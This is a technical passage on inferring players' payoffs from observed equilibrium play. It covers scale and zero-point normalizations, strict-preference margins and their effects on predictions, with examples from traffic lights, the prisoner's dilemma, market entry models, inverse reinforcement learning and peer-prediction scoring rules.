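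With the weight on a dollar set to 1, regret is an amount of money. If an hour is worth $5, the 10 minutes saved were worth $0.83, and paying $2 for them was a mistake of $1.17. If an hour is worth $12, the 12 minutes lost were worth $2.40, and losing them to save $1 was a mistake of $1.40. Minimizing regret therefore selects $5 an hour.

With the weight on a minute set to 1, regret is measured in minutes. At $5 an hour, a dollar is worth 12 minutes, so paying $2 to save 10 minutes was a mistake of 14 minutes. At $12 an hour, a dollar is worth 5 minutes, so losing 12 minutes to save $1 was a mistake of 7 minutes. The value with the least regret is now $12 an hour. Under both rules, values between $5 and $12 give regret between the amounts at those two values.

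| Rule | Value of an hour with least regret |
|---|---|
| Weight on a dollar equals 1 | $5 |
| Weight on a minute equals 1 | $12 |
| Non-negative weights on minutes and dollars sum to one | $5 |
| Non-negative weights on hours and dollars sum to one | $12 |

When the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, measuring time in hours instead of minutes changes the answer from $5 to $12. The answer also depends on units if the observer fixes the length of the weight vector instead. If the observer does this without restricting the signs, some weights fit both choices perfectly but describe a driver who wants to lose both time and money, and who enjoys losing a dollar as much as losing somewhere between 5 and 12 minutes. The sign restrictions in the other rules prevent this absurd answer.

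An observer with inconsistent data should have a reason for choosing a particular scale rule and check whether a different rule changes the result. The best reason is usually that one part of the payoff already has a natural unit.

### A payoff term already known in money

If a driver's payoff is w times the minutes saved minus the toll in dollars, the observer doesn't need to impose a scale. The weight on money is still 1, as in the first row of the table, but now there is a reason for it, because the payoff is measured in dollars. Shrinking w no longer shrinks the whole payoff. At w = 0 the driver cares only about money, so paying $2 to save 10 minutes would be a mistake of $2. The observer can therefore test w = 0 against the driver's choices, whereas a payoff that is zero everywhere is consistent with any choice.

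This excludes a driver who doesn't care about money or would rather pay more. It also assumes that each extra dollar matters as much as the last, which is reasonable for small tolls but less so for rent.

The known term can also come from a change in the rules. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* covers cases in which the observer knows the amounts, such as taxes, that were added to the players' payoffs. Suppose the city charges each driver 50 cents for going through the crossing, and the drivers keep obeying the light as before. The charge lowers the payoff from going, so the gain from stopping when the other goes rises from p to p + 0.5, and the gain from going when the other stops falls from q to q − 0.5. The driver on green still goes, so q must be at least 0.5. Play before the charge implies q ≤ 2p, so p must be at least 0.25. An indifferent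 driver would have stopped to save the 50 cents, so p = q = 0 no longer fits. If both drivers always stop once the charge reaches $3, then q is at most 3, so not having to wait is worth between 50 cents and $3.

The same paper considers observers who see what the players earn as well as what they do, such as the quarterly revenue of two competing firms or the time that commuters spend in traffic. One such figure does not rule out constant payoffs. Aumann's drivers expect 0.4 · 7 + 0.4 · 2 + 0.2 · 6 = 4.8, and drivers who got 4.8 in every outcome would expect the same. But if the expected payoff differs between two records of the same game, no constant can explain both. The observer can solve for the whole payoff table, including its scale, with as many linearly independent records as the table has entries.

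Small changes in the game between records can spoil this if the records are too similar. In the paper's example with four outcomes, each record puts probability 0.25 + ε on a different outcome and splits the rest evenly among the other three. Two payoff tables can then differ by at least δ(1/ε − 2) and both still explain the data, where δ limits how far the payoffs may vary between records. For ε = 0.01, this is 98 times δ.

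Money also matters for comparing players, because a scale rule normally applies to each player separately. To give more green time to the driver who minds waiting more, the city would need to compare the two drivers' values of q. Setting p = 1 for both assumes that a crash is equally bad for both, which we can't confirm from any record of play. Dollars at least measure what each driver would pay to avoid a wait, though a rich driver might pay more to avoid the same annoyance.

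### How noisy data flatten the estimated payoffs

A scale rule stops all the weights from shrinking together, but the weights that make a player's own action matter can still shrink relative to the others. Feik and colleagues observed something like this when they compared their loss with the older method of Bertsimas and colleagues.

The older method applies to games in which players choose quantities, such as how much to produce, and their payoffs are smooth and concave. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by a small move in any permitted direction, a condition known as a variational inequality. The method finds weights that make the observed actions satisfy this condition as closely as possible. Its loss multiplies the slope of each player's payoff at the observed action by the longest available move uphill.

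Consider a firm that can produce any amount from 0 to 1. An observer records an output of 0.55, and under some candidate weights the slope of the firm's profit there is −0.05, so the firm would gain by producing less. It can cut output by at most 0.55, so the older loss is 0.05 · 0.55 = 0.0275, whatever the shape of the profit curve elsewhere. The suboptimality loss is the most the firm could have gained by changing its output. If the slope falls by 1 per unit of output, the best output is 0.5 and the firm missed a gain of only 0.00125. If the slope falls by 0.1 per unit, the best output is 0.05 and the firm missed 0.0125, ten times as much. For a given slope at the recorded output, a less curved profit function increases the suboptimality loss but does not affect the older one.

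This matters with noisy data, because no single set of weights makes the slope zero at every recorded output. A method based only on these slopes can reduce them all by fitting flatter payoffs.

Feik and colleagues tested both methods on simulated Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. There were 20 firms and 7 markets, and each firm could sell in only some of them. The unknown weights described demand and the firms' costs. The researchers drew 50 games at random, computed equilibria under varying market conditions and added random errors to the outputs. In the main comparison, they trained each method on 20 observations per game and tested how well it predicted the equilibria under 50 new sets of conditions.

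With almost no noise, both methods predicted nearly perfectly. Once the noise reached about 5% of the size of the equilibrium outputs, the older method's prediction error rose sharply and its estimate of the game's curvature collapsed. The suboptimality method's error grew gradually, and its curvature estimate stayed positive at every noise level tested. With noisy data, extra observations made the older method's predictions worse but improved the suboptimality method's. Bertsimas and colleagues say they want a model that predicts well and don't claim that it reflects the true mechanism, so poor predictions are a failure by their own standard.

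A theorem in the newer paper helps to explain the pattern. It relates the suboptimality loss to the prediction error, meaning the squared distance between the observed play and the nearest equilibrium under the estimated weights:

(μ − L/2) · prediction error ≤ suboptimality loss ≤ older loss.

Here μ measures how strongly the players' incentives pull play back towards equilibrium, and L limits how quickly the slope of a player's payoff can change. If μ is greater than L/2, a small loss guarantees a small prediction error. But μ, L and the loss are all proportional to the weights, so at zero weights the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0 and the prediction error could be anything. The older method has a similar guarantee with μ alone on the left, which also fails to limit the error when the estimated μ falls to zero.

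The suboptimality loss has no advantage when a player's payoff is linear in their own action, because the two losses are then equal. This is the case in games with payoff tables where players randomize independently, since each player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities. For example, the two losses are equal for a driver choosing how often to stop at a failed light.

The suggested normalization also does not exclude degenerate payoffs in the Cournot game itself. A firm's profit depends on the baseline price in a market and the firm's unit cost there only through their difference. Suppose the baseline price in one market equals the unit cost of every firm that sells there, and all the other weights are zero. These weights are non-negative and can be rescaled to sum to one, but every firm makes zero profit whatever anybody produces, so the suboptimality loss is zero for any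 data. Feik and colleagues offer the normalization only as an example, and their estimates did not end up at this point, so something else must have prevented that. If the observer could see the prices firms received, revenue would be a term known in money, and these weights would fail as soon as a firm sold anything at a positive price that the baseline price was too low to explain.

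## Fixing the zero point of payoffs

A scale rule doesn't fix the opponent-only part of a player's payoffs, which has no effect on obedience gains. Researchers usually fix that part by convention. The zero-action rule sets the payoff of one chosen action to zero whatever the others do. Another convention, the averaging rule, makes payoffs average zero across the player's own actions for each combination of the others' actions.

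To apply the zero-action rule to a payoff table, subtract the payoff of the chosen action x₀ from every entry in the same column:

uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x₀, a₋ᵢ).

The averaging rule removes the nonstrategic part, which is the column's average over the player's m actions:

uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) − (1/m) Σ uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ), summed over the actions y.

Candogan and colleagues call two games strategically equivalent if each player's payoff differences between their own actions are the same in both. Each rule for fixing the zero point picks exactly one game from every class of equivalent games.

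Roth's traffic-light payoffs already satisfy the zero-action rule, because stopping always gives 0. If the observer sets the payoff from stopping to zero in Aumann's table, going gives −2 when the other driver goes and 1 when the other driver stops. In general, these two entries are −p and q.

Neither rule removes indifference, because either one turns an opponent-only table into a table of zeros, which satisfies both rules. But since every degenerate table becomes this same table, some scale rules become more effective. For example, fixing the length of the payoff vector would otherwise exclude only the all-zero table, but after either zero-point rule it excludes every degenerate table.

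Other combinations conflict. Under the averaging rule every table sums to zero, so none can satisfy Kuleshov and Schrijvers' condition that the payoffs sum to one. If stopping is worth zero at the crossing, the entries sum to q − p, which a positive factor can rescale to 1 only if q is greater than p. Aumann's and Roth's drivers both have p greater than q, so they meet the condition only if going is worth zero instead, which makes the sum p − q.

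### A dilemma that disappears

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has reason to defect (betray the other), but both would be better off if both cooperated. The table shows one player's payoffs in a standard version of the game, followed by the same payoffs under each rule.

| Outcome | Original payoff | Averaging rule | Cooperating set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | −1 | 0 |
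| Player cooperates, other defects | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In all three versions, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so both players defect. In the original, each of them gets 2 less than they would from mutual cooperation. Under either rule, mutual defection is better for both than mutual cooperation. Someone who trusted the recovered payoffs would conclude that the players don't need a way to enforce agreements.

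A cleverer rule would not solve this, because real players could have any of these payoffs and would all behave alike. Candogan and colleagues prove that changing only the nonstrategic part of a game can make its Nash equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Here, adding 5 to a player's payoff whenever the other defects is enough. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 6, and if only one defects, both get 5. The incentives to defect are still 2 and 1, but mutual defection is now the best outcome for both players.

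Equilibrium play in a one-shot game therefore gives no information about how a player values the others' actions, except for how those actions affect which of the player's own actions is best. Any claim about whether the players are well off, or would be better off elsewhere, depends on the zero-point rule or on evidence from outside the game.

The engineer deciding on a backup generator for the traffic light has this problem even if she knows the drivers' incentives perfectly. Suppose p = 2 and q = 1, and she compares a driver's expected payoff under the working light with the expected payoff in the symmetric equilibrium without it.

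| Payoff table, all with p = 2 and q = 1 | With light | Without light | Value of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann's payoffs | 4.80 | 4.67 | 0.13 |
| Stopping set to zero | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Averaging rule | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Going set to zero | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Aumann's payoffs, plus 6 if the other stops | 8.40 | 8.67 | −0.27 |

In the last row, the light makes the driver worse off. The other driver goes 40% of the time with the light and only a third of the time without it, so a driver with a strong enough dislike of the other driver going would prefer the light to stay broken.

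### When staying out is worth nothing

Economists often apply the zero-action rule to firms that decide whether to enter a market, with staying out as the action worth zero. *Estimating Static Models of Strategic Interactions* (Bajari, Hong and colleagues, 2005) uses it for games in which all players choose once, at the same time. Each firm knows the market's characteristics and a random shock to its own profits, but not its rivals' shocks. An observer who knows the distribution of the shocks can use how often a firm enters to infer how much more it expects to earn by entering than by staying out, but not either amount separately. The paper therefore assumes that staying out gives zero whatever the other firms do, and mentions that other normalizations would also work.

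The assumption that staying out pays zero is close to the truth for a firm with no other business. But an airline that stays off a route may still lose passengers on a neighbouring route when a rival enters. Suppose the rival's entry costs the airline 10 if it flies the route and 4 if it doesn't. An observer who sets the payoff of staying out to zero will estimate the rival's effect as 6. This is the right number for predicting whether the airline enters, since that decision depends on the difference between the payoffs of flying and staying out. But a regulator who read it as the harm done to the airline would understate the harm if the airline flies the route and overstate it if it doesn't.

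The rule makes even less literal sense in Bajari and colleagues' application, which studies analysts' recommendations for technology stocks between 1998 and 2003. Analysts choose between recommendations such as "buy", "hold" and "sell", and they have reasons to stay in line with their peers. None of these choices takes an analyst out of the game, so setting the payoff from one of them to zero whatever the peers recommend could only be a convention.

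Fixing the zero point also isn't enough to recover the remaining payoffs in this kind of game. With three firms, a firm's payoff from entering can take four values, one for each combination of its two rivals' choices. The firm doesn't know what the rivals will do, so its entry frequency in one kind of market reveals only a weighted average of the four. Bajari and colleagues therefore need a variable that affects the rivals' entry but not the firm's own profits directly, such as the rivals' productivity. If this variable takes at least four values that change the weights in different enough ways, the observer can solve for all four payoffs.

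### Which predictions survive

An arbitrary zero point is harmless if every choice of it leads to the same prediction. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows when this happens for a single decision-maker. When today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's circumstances, the zero point doesn't affect predictions that depend only on payoff differences. The observer can then predict the effect of adding a known amount to the payoff of an action, or of removing an action. The effect of a policy that multiplies the payoffs of different actions by different factors does depend on the zero point. So does the effect of adding a new action, unless its payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of existing ones.

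In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a fine of 2.5 for defecting exceeds both gains from defecting, so both players will cooperate under any zero-point rule. Suppose the authorities instead take half of a defector's payoff. With the original payoffs, defecting against a cooperator then gives 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. If the observer sets the payoff from cooperating to zero, defecting against a cooperator gives 1 instead of 2, which is still more than zero, so the observer predicts that both players will go on defecting.

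Kalouptsidi and colleagues also prove that adding known amounts to payoffs has a predictable effect on the decision-maker's own welfare. This result does not hold in games where other players respond too. When the fine moves both players from defection to cooperation, nobody pays it, and each player gains 2 under the original payoffs. Each loses 1.5 under the averaged payoffs, and 1 with the payoff from cooperating set to zero. All three versions predict the same behaviour, but the fine makes the players better off only under the original payoffs.

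### Games played over many steps

When a game has many steps, payoffs and choices can depend on a state, such as which firms are already in the market, and today's actions help to determine tomorrow's state. Another kind of change to the payoffs is then invisible. Take any function φ of the state, and add

β · φ(next state) − φ(current state)

to a player's payoff at every step, where β is the discount factor, the weight that the player gives to a payoff one step later. The amount β · φ(next state) that the player gets at one step cancels against the −φ that the same state brings a step later, when the player discounts it by β. If the game goes on long enough, all that remains of the whole series is −φ(initial state), which no action can change. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, use a shift of this form, with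 an arbitrary function of market conditions, to prove that a firm's costs are not recoverable from its choices.

Opponent-only payoffs, however, can become visible over many steps, because a player's action today may influence what the others do tomorrow. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely, the opponent copies the player's previous move, and β is 0.9. With the original payoffs, cooperating in every round is best, since it gives 3 each time, while permanent defection gives 5 once and 1 from then on. With the averaged payoffs, the player should always defect, because cooperating lowers the current payoff by at least 1 and raises the next one by only 0.5. A player who keeps cooperating therefore reveals something about the value of the other's cooperation that observing a single round would not show. This also means an observer can't apply a zero-point rule round by round and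 expect the equilibria of the repeated game to stay the same.

### Entry costs and scrap values

Economists who study entry and exit over many years face this problem in practice. In Aguirregabiria and Suzuki's model, a firm pays an entry cost when it enters a market and a fixed cost in every year it is active, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves, for example by selling its land and equipment. The observer knows the firm's revenue net of variable costs and sees when it enters and leaves. These data reveal only two combinations of the three unknowns:

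- the entry cost minus the scrap value under the same market conditions;
- the fixed cost plus the entry cost, minus the discounted scrap value that the firm expects next year.

Researchers usually set the scrap value to zero, which assumes that inactivity is worth nothing even to a firm that has just left the market. Others set the fixed cost to zero. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki show that if the scrap value is set to zero, the estimated entry cost is the true entry cost minus the scrap value. If the fixed cost is set to zero instead, the estimate is the true entry cost plus the discounted fixed costs of staying in the market forever. Data on competing firms provide additional ways to test the model, but they don't separate the entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value.

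Kalouptsidi and colleagues calculate how much this matters for a simulated firm whose true costs they know. Demand can be high, medium or low, and β is 0.95. They compare two subsidies that both reduce the true entry cost from 9 to 8.1, one by paying a flat 0.9 and the other by paying 10% of the entry cost. The probabilities in the table are for medium demand.

| | True payoffs | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
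|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost per year | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Probability of entering, no subsidy | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Probability of entering, flat subsidy | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Probability of entering, 10% subsidy | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| Probability of staying, no subsidy | 80.9% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Probability of staying, 10% subsidy | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |

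The three columns describe firms that behave identically without a subsidy, even though the estimates differ widely. Compared with the true firm, the firm in the last column pays 104.5 more to enter, gets 5.5 more in every further year it stays, and receives 110 more when it leaves. These differences amount to a refundable deposit, which doesn't affect the firm's decisions because 110 next year is worth exactly 104.5 today at a discount factor of 0.95. A firm that stays can be thought of as collecting the 110, depositing 104.5 again and keeping 5.5.

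A flat subsidy does not change the deposit either, so all three columns give the same prediction. A percentage subsidy also applies to the deposit. In the last column, ten percent of the entry cost of 113.5 is 11.35, a subsidy so large that the predicted firm leaves the market almost every time in order to enter again. In the middle column, ten percent of −0.5 is a small charge, so the column predicts slightly less entry, when the subsidy actually increases entry. The middle column predicts that the value of a firm outside the market falls by 0.29, and the last column predicts that it rises by 88.8. The true gain is 5.4.

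Using a cost from another market causes similar errors. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues replace the firm's entry cost with that of a second market, the true cost falls by 3, from 9 to 6. The estimated cost falls by only 1.1 with scrap values set to zero in both markets, and by 50.5 with fixed costs set to zero. At low demand, the true probability of entering rises from 73% to 91%, while the two sets of estimates predict 82% and 100%, respectively.

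Changes in how the state evolves are harder to classify. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that a new pattern of demand has the same predicted effect under every rule if demand affects only the known part of profits. In an example from Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, the variable that changes is the price of land, which also affects the scrap value. Stores must own land to enter a market, and its average price falls from 10 to 9. The true effect at any given current price is that fewer firms enter, because they expect cheaper land later, and more leave, because they expect to sell for less if they wait.

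An observer who sets the scrap value to zero predicts the opposite. At a land price of 10, the true entry cost is 16.5, but the observer estimates only 6, because the firm could get 10.5 back by leaving. The estimated entry cost hardly depends on the price of land, while the estimated fixed cost depends on it far too much. The observer therefore mistakes cheaper land in future for lower running costs. At a price of 10, the observer predicts that the probability of entering will rise from 5.3% to 7.3%, but it falls. Averaged over all land prices, the probability does rise because land is cheaper, but it goes from 7.1% to 10.4%, while the observer predicts 15.1%.

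The same reasoning applies to published research. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki discuss a study of ready-mix concrete that varies the uncertainty of demand and sets scrap values to zero. They consider the zero scrap values harmless as long as demand doesn't affect what a plant is worth when it closes. In a study of exporters that analyses a 20% devaluation of the home currency, setting scrap values to zero is safe only if everything a firm would sell on leaving the foreign market is at home, because the value of a foreign subsidiary would change with the exchange rate.

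### A test with farmland

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also test a zero-point rule on real data about American landowners who decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model by Scott set the cost of leaving a field without crops to zero, apart from measured returns, no matter how long the field had already gone without crops. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimate the model with and without this rule, using farmland resale prices as a direct measure of what a field is worth to its owner, and they reject the rule based on the data.

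With the rule, planting crops costs on average $722 an acre if the field had crops the year before and $2,584 if it lay unused for a year. Without the rule, the figures are $1,229 and $1,119. The figures without the rule are easier to believe, because a year's rest lets the soil recover nutrients and should not make planting three times as expensive.

Both versions estimate the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57, so cropland grows by about 5.7% if returns rise by 10%. A change in returns affects only a part of the payoff that the data determine. But the two versions disagree about a rise in replanting costs designed to resemble a fertilizer tax. The model predicts 32% more cropland with the rule and 16% less with land prices instead. The second prediction assumes that a field sells for exactly what it is worth to its owner, but buyers and sellers provide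 at least some evidence about that.

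## Requiring a strict preference for the observed play

Under degenerate payoffs, every obedience gain is zero. An observer can therefore exclude these payoffs by assuming that players strictly prefer what they do, so that switching to another action would make them worse off. Among the remaining payoffs, this assumption also favours those that separate the observed play most clearly from its alternatives.

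### Ng and Russell's largest gap

Ng and Russell made the proposal for a single decision-maker in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their decision-maker moves between states, such as the squares of a grid, and each state has an unknown reward. In every state, the observer compares the long-run value of the observed action with the value of the best alternative. The method then looks for the rewards that maximize

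Σ (value of observed action − value of best alternative) − λ Σ |reward|,

where both sums run over the states. The observed action must be optimal in every state, and no reward may exceed a fixed bound in absolute value. Without the bound there would be no maximum, because doubling the rewards doubles every gap. The penalty λ favours rewards that are zero in most states.

The gaps and the penalty are both proportional to the rewards, so a larger λ doesn't shrink the whole solution gradually. Suppose a driver once chose a route that saved 5 minutes, and the payoff is w per minute, with w between −1 and 1. For positive w, the gap minus the penalty is 5w − λw, so the best w is 1 if λ is below 5 and 0 if λ is above 5. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, calculate such a threshold for the general problem and prove that all-zero rewards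 are optimal from there on. They recommend a λ slightly below the threshold, which a program can find by bisection.

On a 16 by 16 grid where one move in ten went in a random direction, Zhu and colleagues recovered rewards with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true ones (1 would be a perfect match up to scale). The best actions under the recovered rewards matched the observed ones in 94% of the squares. Since the method requires the observed action to be optimal everywhere, the other 6% are presumably ties. Ties are possible because the method maximizes a sum of gaps, so large gaps in some states can offset zero gaps in others.

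The method also needs consistent data. Zhu and colleagues simulate a snake that chases one reward after another, so it goes left from a square and later goes right from the same square. No single reward function explains both moves well, and they warn that the original program is then likely to return zero. They instead cut the record wherever the goal changes and estimate separate rewards for each piece, which requires knowing or guessing when the changes occur.

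### A margin of 1 and the smallest payoffs

A stricter rule sets a margin for every comparison. In a game, the observer requires

Gᵢ(x→y) ≥ 1

for every action x that player i uses and every alternative y, and chooses the smallest payoffs that satisfy this. This excludes degenerate payoffs and also fixes the scale, since one can multiply any payoffs with positive gains until the smallest gain is exactly 1, and multiplying further only makes them larger.

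Minimizing the size of the payoffs while requiring a smallest gain of at least 1 is equivalent to fixing their size and maximizing the smallest gain. If payoffs of size 1 have a smallest gain of r > 0, dividing them by r gives payoffs of size 1/r with a smallest gain of 1, so the largest r corresponds to the smallest size. The version with a required margin is a convex problem, unlike the version with a fixed size.

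If the observer measures size by Euclidean length, the rule also fixes the zero point. Subtracting each column's average leaves every gain unchanged and reduces the table's length, unless the averages are already zero. The smallest table therefore satisfies the averaging rule and is just as unsuitable for judging welfare.

The choice of 1 as the margin is arbitrary, since a margin of 100 would give the same payoffs multiplied by 100. The size of the margin matters, however, if part of the payoff is already in money. If a driver's payoff includes the toll in dollars, a margin of 1 on each choice requires the chosen route to be at least a dollar better than every alternative. A driver who chose a route that was only 20 cents better would violate this requirement.

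It also matters whether the margin applies to Gᵢ(x→y) or to the expected gain once x has come up. Gᵢ includes the probability of x, so an action that comes up 1% of the time needs an advantage of 100 on those occasions to reach a margin of 1. With the expected gain after x, an advantage of 1 is enough. Applying the margin to Gᵢ therefore attributes very strong preferences to players who do something rarely, and nothing in the record supports this.

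Finally, a margin excludes payoffs on the edge of the fitting set. At the crossing, a driver who wants to avoid a crash but doesn't mind waiting has q = 0. This driver gains nothing by going on green, so rescaling the payoffs can't create a margin.

### When strict payoffs exist

Whether any payoffs meet the margin depends on the player's beliefs. Let bₓ be player i's belief about the others after the recommendation x, so that bₓ(a₋ᵢ) is σ(x, a₋ᵢ) divided by the total probability of x. Let ‖bₓ‖² be the sum of the squares of these probabilities. For every action x that the player uses, set

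uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) = 2bₓ(a₋ᵢ) − ‖bₓ‖².

A player with the recommendation x expects 2‖bₓ‖² − ‖bₓ‖² = ‖bₓ‖² from obeying. Playing another used action y instead gives 2bₓ·b_y − ‖b_y‖², where bₓ·b_y multiplies the two beliefs entry by entry and adds up the products. The difference is

‖bₓ‖² − 2bₓ·b_y + ‖b_y‖² = ‖bₓ − b_y‖².

This is the squared distance between the two beliefs, which is positive unless they are identical. Multiplying it by the probability of x gives the obedience gain Gᵢ(x→y). Actions the player never uses can have a payoff of −1 in every outcome, which makes them strictly worse than obeying because ‖bₓ‖² is always positive.

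If two actions a player uses come with the same belief, the player is indifferent between them in any equilibrium, so no payoffs can make both preferences strict. Payoffs under which a player strictly prefers every recommendation therefore exist exactly when each action the player uses comes with a different belief.

At the crossing, a driver's beliefs about whether the other goes or stops are (0, 1) on green and (2/3, 1/3) on red, and the squared distance between them is 4/9 + 4/9 = 8/9. A driver therefore expects to gain 8/9 by obeying either light. Weighted by how often each light comes up, the obedience gains are 0.36 for green and 0.53 for red. The formula gives these payoffs:

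| | Other driver goes | Other driver stops |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes | −1 | 1 |
| Driver stops | 7/9 | 1/9 |

So p = 16/9 and q = 8/9, which is Aumann's pair, p = 2 and q = 1, multiplied by 8/9. The agreement is a coincidence, because the formula uses only the probabilities in the record and would give the same payoffs whatever actions "Go" and "Stop" stood for.

Stopping becomes better than going once the probability that the other driver goes exceeds q/(p + q). In the record, a driver assigns this event probability 0 on green and 2/3 on red, so any threshold strictly between those values makes both drivers strictly obedient. The formula puts the threshold halfway, at 1/3. Roth's payoffs put it at 1/101, which also makes both drivers strictly obedient.

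### The same formula as a payment for honesty

The expression 2bₓ(a₋ᵢ) − ‖bₓ‖² is the quadratic scoring rule, a way of paying people for honest forecasts. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, use such rules to pay for product reviews when nobody can check whether a review is true. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a reviewer has a pleasant experience 85% of the time if it is good and 45% if it is bad.

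A reviewer expects the next reviewer to have a pleasant experience with probability 0.71 if her own was pleasant and 0.54 if it was unpleasant. If the site paid reviewers for agreeing with each other, she would do better by lying after an unpleasant experience. Miller and colleagues instead use her report to calculate the probability that the next reviewer will report a pleasant experience, then score that forecast against what the next reviewer reports. With the quadratic rule, honesty earns her 2 · (0.71 − 0.54)², or about 0.06 points, more than lying, provided the other reviewer is honest.

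The designer of the payments thus solves an inverse equilibrium problem. She starts from the joint play she wants, honest reporting, and looks for payoffs that make it a strict equilibrium. She also has to exclude degenerate payoffs. Miller and colleagues point out that without payments the reviewers would be indifferent, so every reporting strategy would be an equilibrium. They also prove that different experiences lead to different beliefs, except in special cases that have probability zero if one picks the underlying probabilities at random.

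Frongillo and Witkowski (2017), in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction*, describe all the payment rules that work. Each rule divides the possible beliefs into regions, one for every report, and honesty is strictly best if each reviewer's belief lies inside the region for her honest report. The regions stay the same if one rescales the payments by a positive number or shifts their zero point by adding an amount that depends only on the other person's report. The quadratic formula above assigns every belief to the report whose belief bₓ is nearest, which is why the threshold at the crossing was halfway.

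A designer can use whichever rule she likes, because the payments become the reviewers' payoffs. An observer of existing players can't choose the rule, because the players' payoffs already determine the boundaries. Strict obedience implies only that those boundaries lie between the observed beliefs.

### How little strictness excludes

If the payoff table can be chosen freely, almost any joint play passes the strictness test, including that of the earlier pair of drivers who crash half the time. Each driver knows for certain what the other is doing, so the beliefs a driver holds under the two instructions are as far apart as possible. The formula again gives them the payoffs of people who like to match. Each driver expects to gain 2 by obeying, compared with 8/9 for the drivers who never crash.

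Strictness alone doesn't exclude many payoffs either. Draisma and colleagues' construction showed that if all the beliefs differ, an arbitrarily small change to any payoffs that fit, even zero payoffs, makes the preference strict. Adding a small multiple of the scoring-rule payoffs is enough. A margin rules out payoffs near zero only because it also sets a minimum size for the gains.

Play that fails the test is often a standard prediction of game theory. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads and tails with equal probability, independently of each other. A player therefore has the same beliefs about the other's coin whether showing heads or tails, so no payoffs, including the true ones, can make the player strictly prefer heads when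 showing heads and tails when showing tails.

The same happens in any Nash equilibrium in which a player randomizes, such as the one at the failed light. An observer could require a margin only against actions that a player never uses, and indifference between the actions the player does use. In matching pennies, though, each player uses both actions, so the margin applies to none of them and zero payoffs fit again.

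With a finite record the margin becomes possible for the wrong reason. Suppose the observer sees these 100 rounds of matching pennies:

| | Other player shows heads | Other player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | 27 | 23 |
| Matcher shows tails | 24 | 26 |

When the matcher shows heads, the other player shows heads 54% of the time, and when the matcher shows tails, 48% of the time. The difference could easily be chance, but it is enough to allow payoffs under which each player strictly prefers the observed play. To prefer heads at 54% and tails at 48%, the matcher must want to match, which is correct. But the other player faces heads 53% of the time when showing heads and 47% when showing tails, so the observer wrongly infers that this player wants to match too. If chance had reversed these differences, both players would seem to want to mismatch, and the observer would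 be wrong about the matcher instead.

The margin also exaggerates these preferences. For the matcher to gain at least 1 on average after either coin, matching must be worth about 16 more than not matching when the other player shows heads, and 17 more when the other player shows tails, whereas the true difference is 2. The more closely the record resembles independent play, the larger the payoffs must be to produce the margin.

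### Margins with some shortfall

Real players make mistakes, so researchers usually let some gains fall short of the margin and minimize the total shortfall plus the size of the payoffs. Support vector machines in machine learning use the same technique to separate two groups of data points with a boundary as far as possible from both.

In *PIE*, Chen, Hajiaghayi and colleagues turned payoff inference into a problem of this kind. Their players respond to a summary of past play that gives recent actions more weight. Each action a player took becomes a point in one group, and the actions available instead become points in the other. The boundary between the groups supplies the payoff function. The paper compares this method with two that have no margin. One averages randomly chosen members of the fitting set, and the other minimizes violations of the players' rationality conditions. Constant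 payoffs violate none of these conditions, so the second method doesn't exclude them.

In simulations with known payoffs, the payoffs inferred by the margin method had a median correlation of 0.73 with the true payoffs, and of 0.66 when players chose at random 30% of the time. Minimizing violations had an overall median of 0.22. Averaging reached 0.45 in a setting without noise, but was close to guessing when 10% of choices were random. Chen and colleagues also used the payoffs they inferred to predict the recorded behaviour of terrorist groups and governments. The median rank correlation was 0.7, compared with 0.114 for the method of Waugh and colleagues. This tests only the predictions, because nobody knows those players' true payoffs.

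Chen and colleagues' simulated players nearly always had a single best action, which suits a margin. Players who randomize on purpose are harder. Suppose the observer of matching pennies knows the exact equilibrium probabilities, and let d be the advantage of heads over tails under some candidate payoffs. The player gains d after heads and −d after tails. With a margin of 1, the average shortfall is

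½(1 − d) + ½(1 + d) = 1

for any d from −1 to 1. No payoffs do better than zero payoffs, and any preference for small payoffs then selects zero. If the stakes are unequal, so that a player shows heads 60% of the time, the average shortfall is 0.6(1 − d) + 0.4(1 + d) = 1 − 0.2d. This is smallest at d = 1, so unless the penalty on size is too strong, the method concludes that the player strictly prefers heads and would always show them.

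### The centre of the fitting set

If strict payoffs exist, there are many of them, and one way to choose is to look for the centre of the fitting set. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues proposed the incenter for this purpose. It is the list of weights θ whose angle to the nearest weights outside the fitting set is as large as possible:

maximize over θ ≠ 0: min angle(θ, θ′), for θ′ outside the interior of the fitting set.

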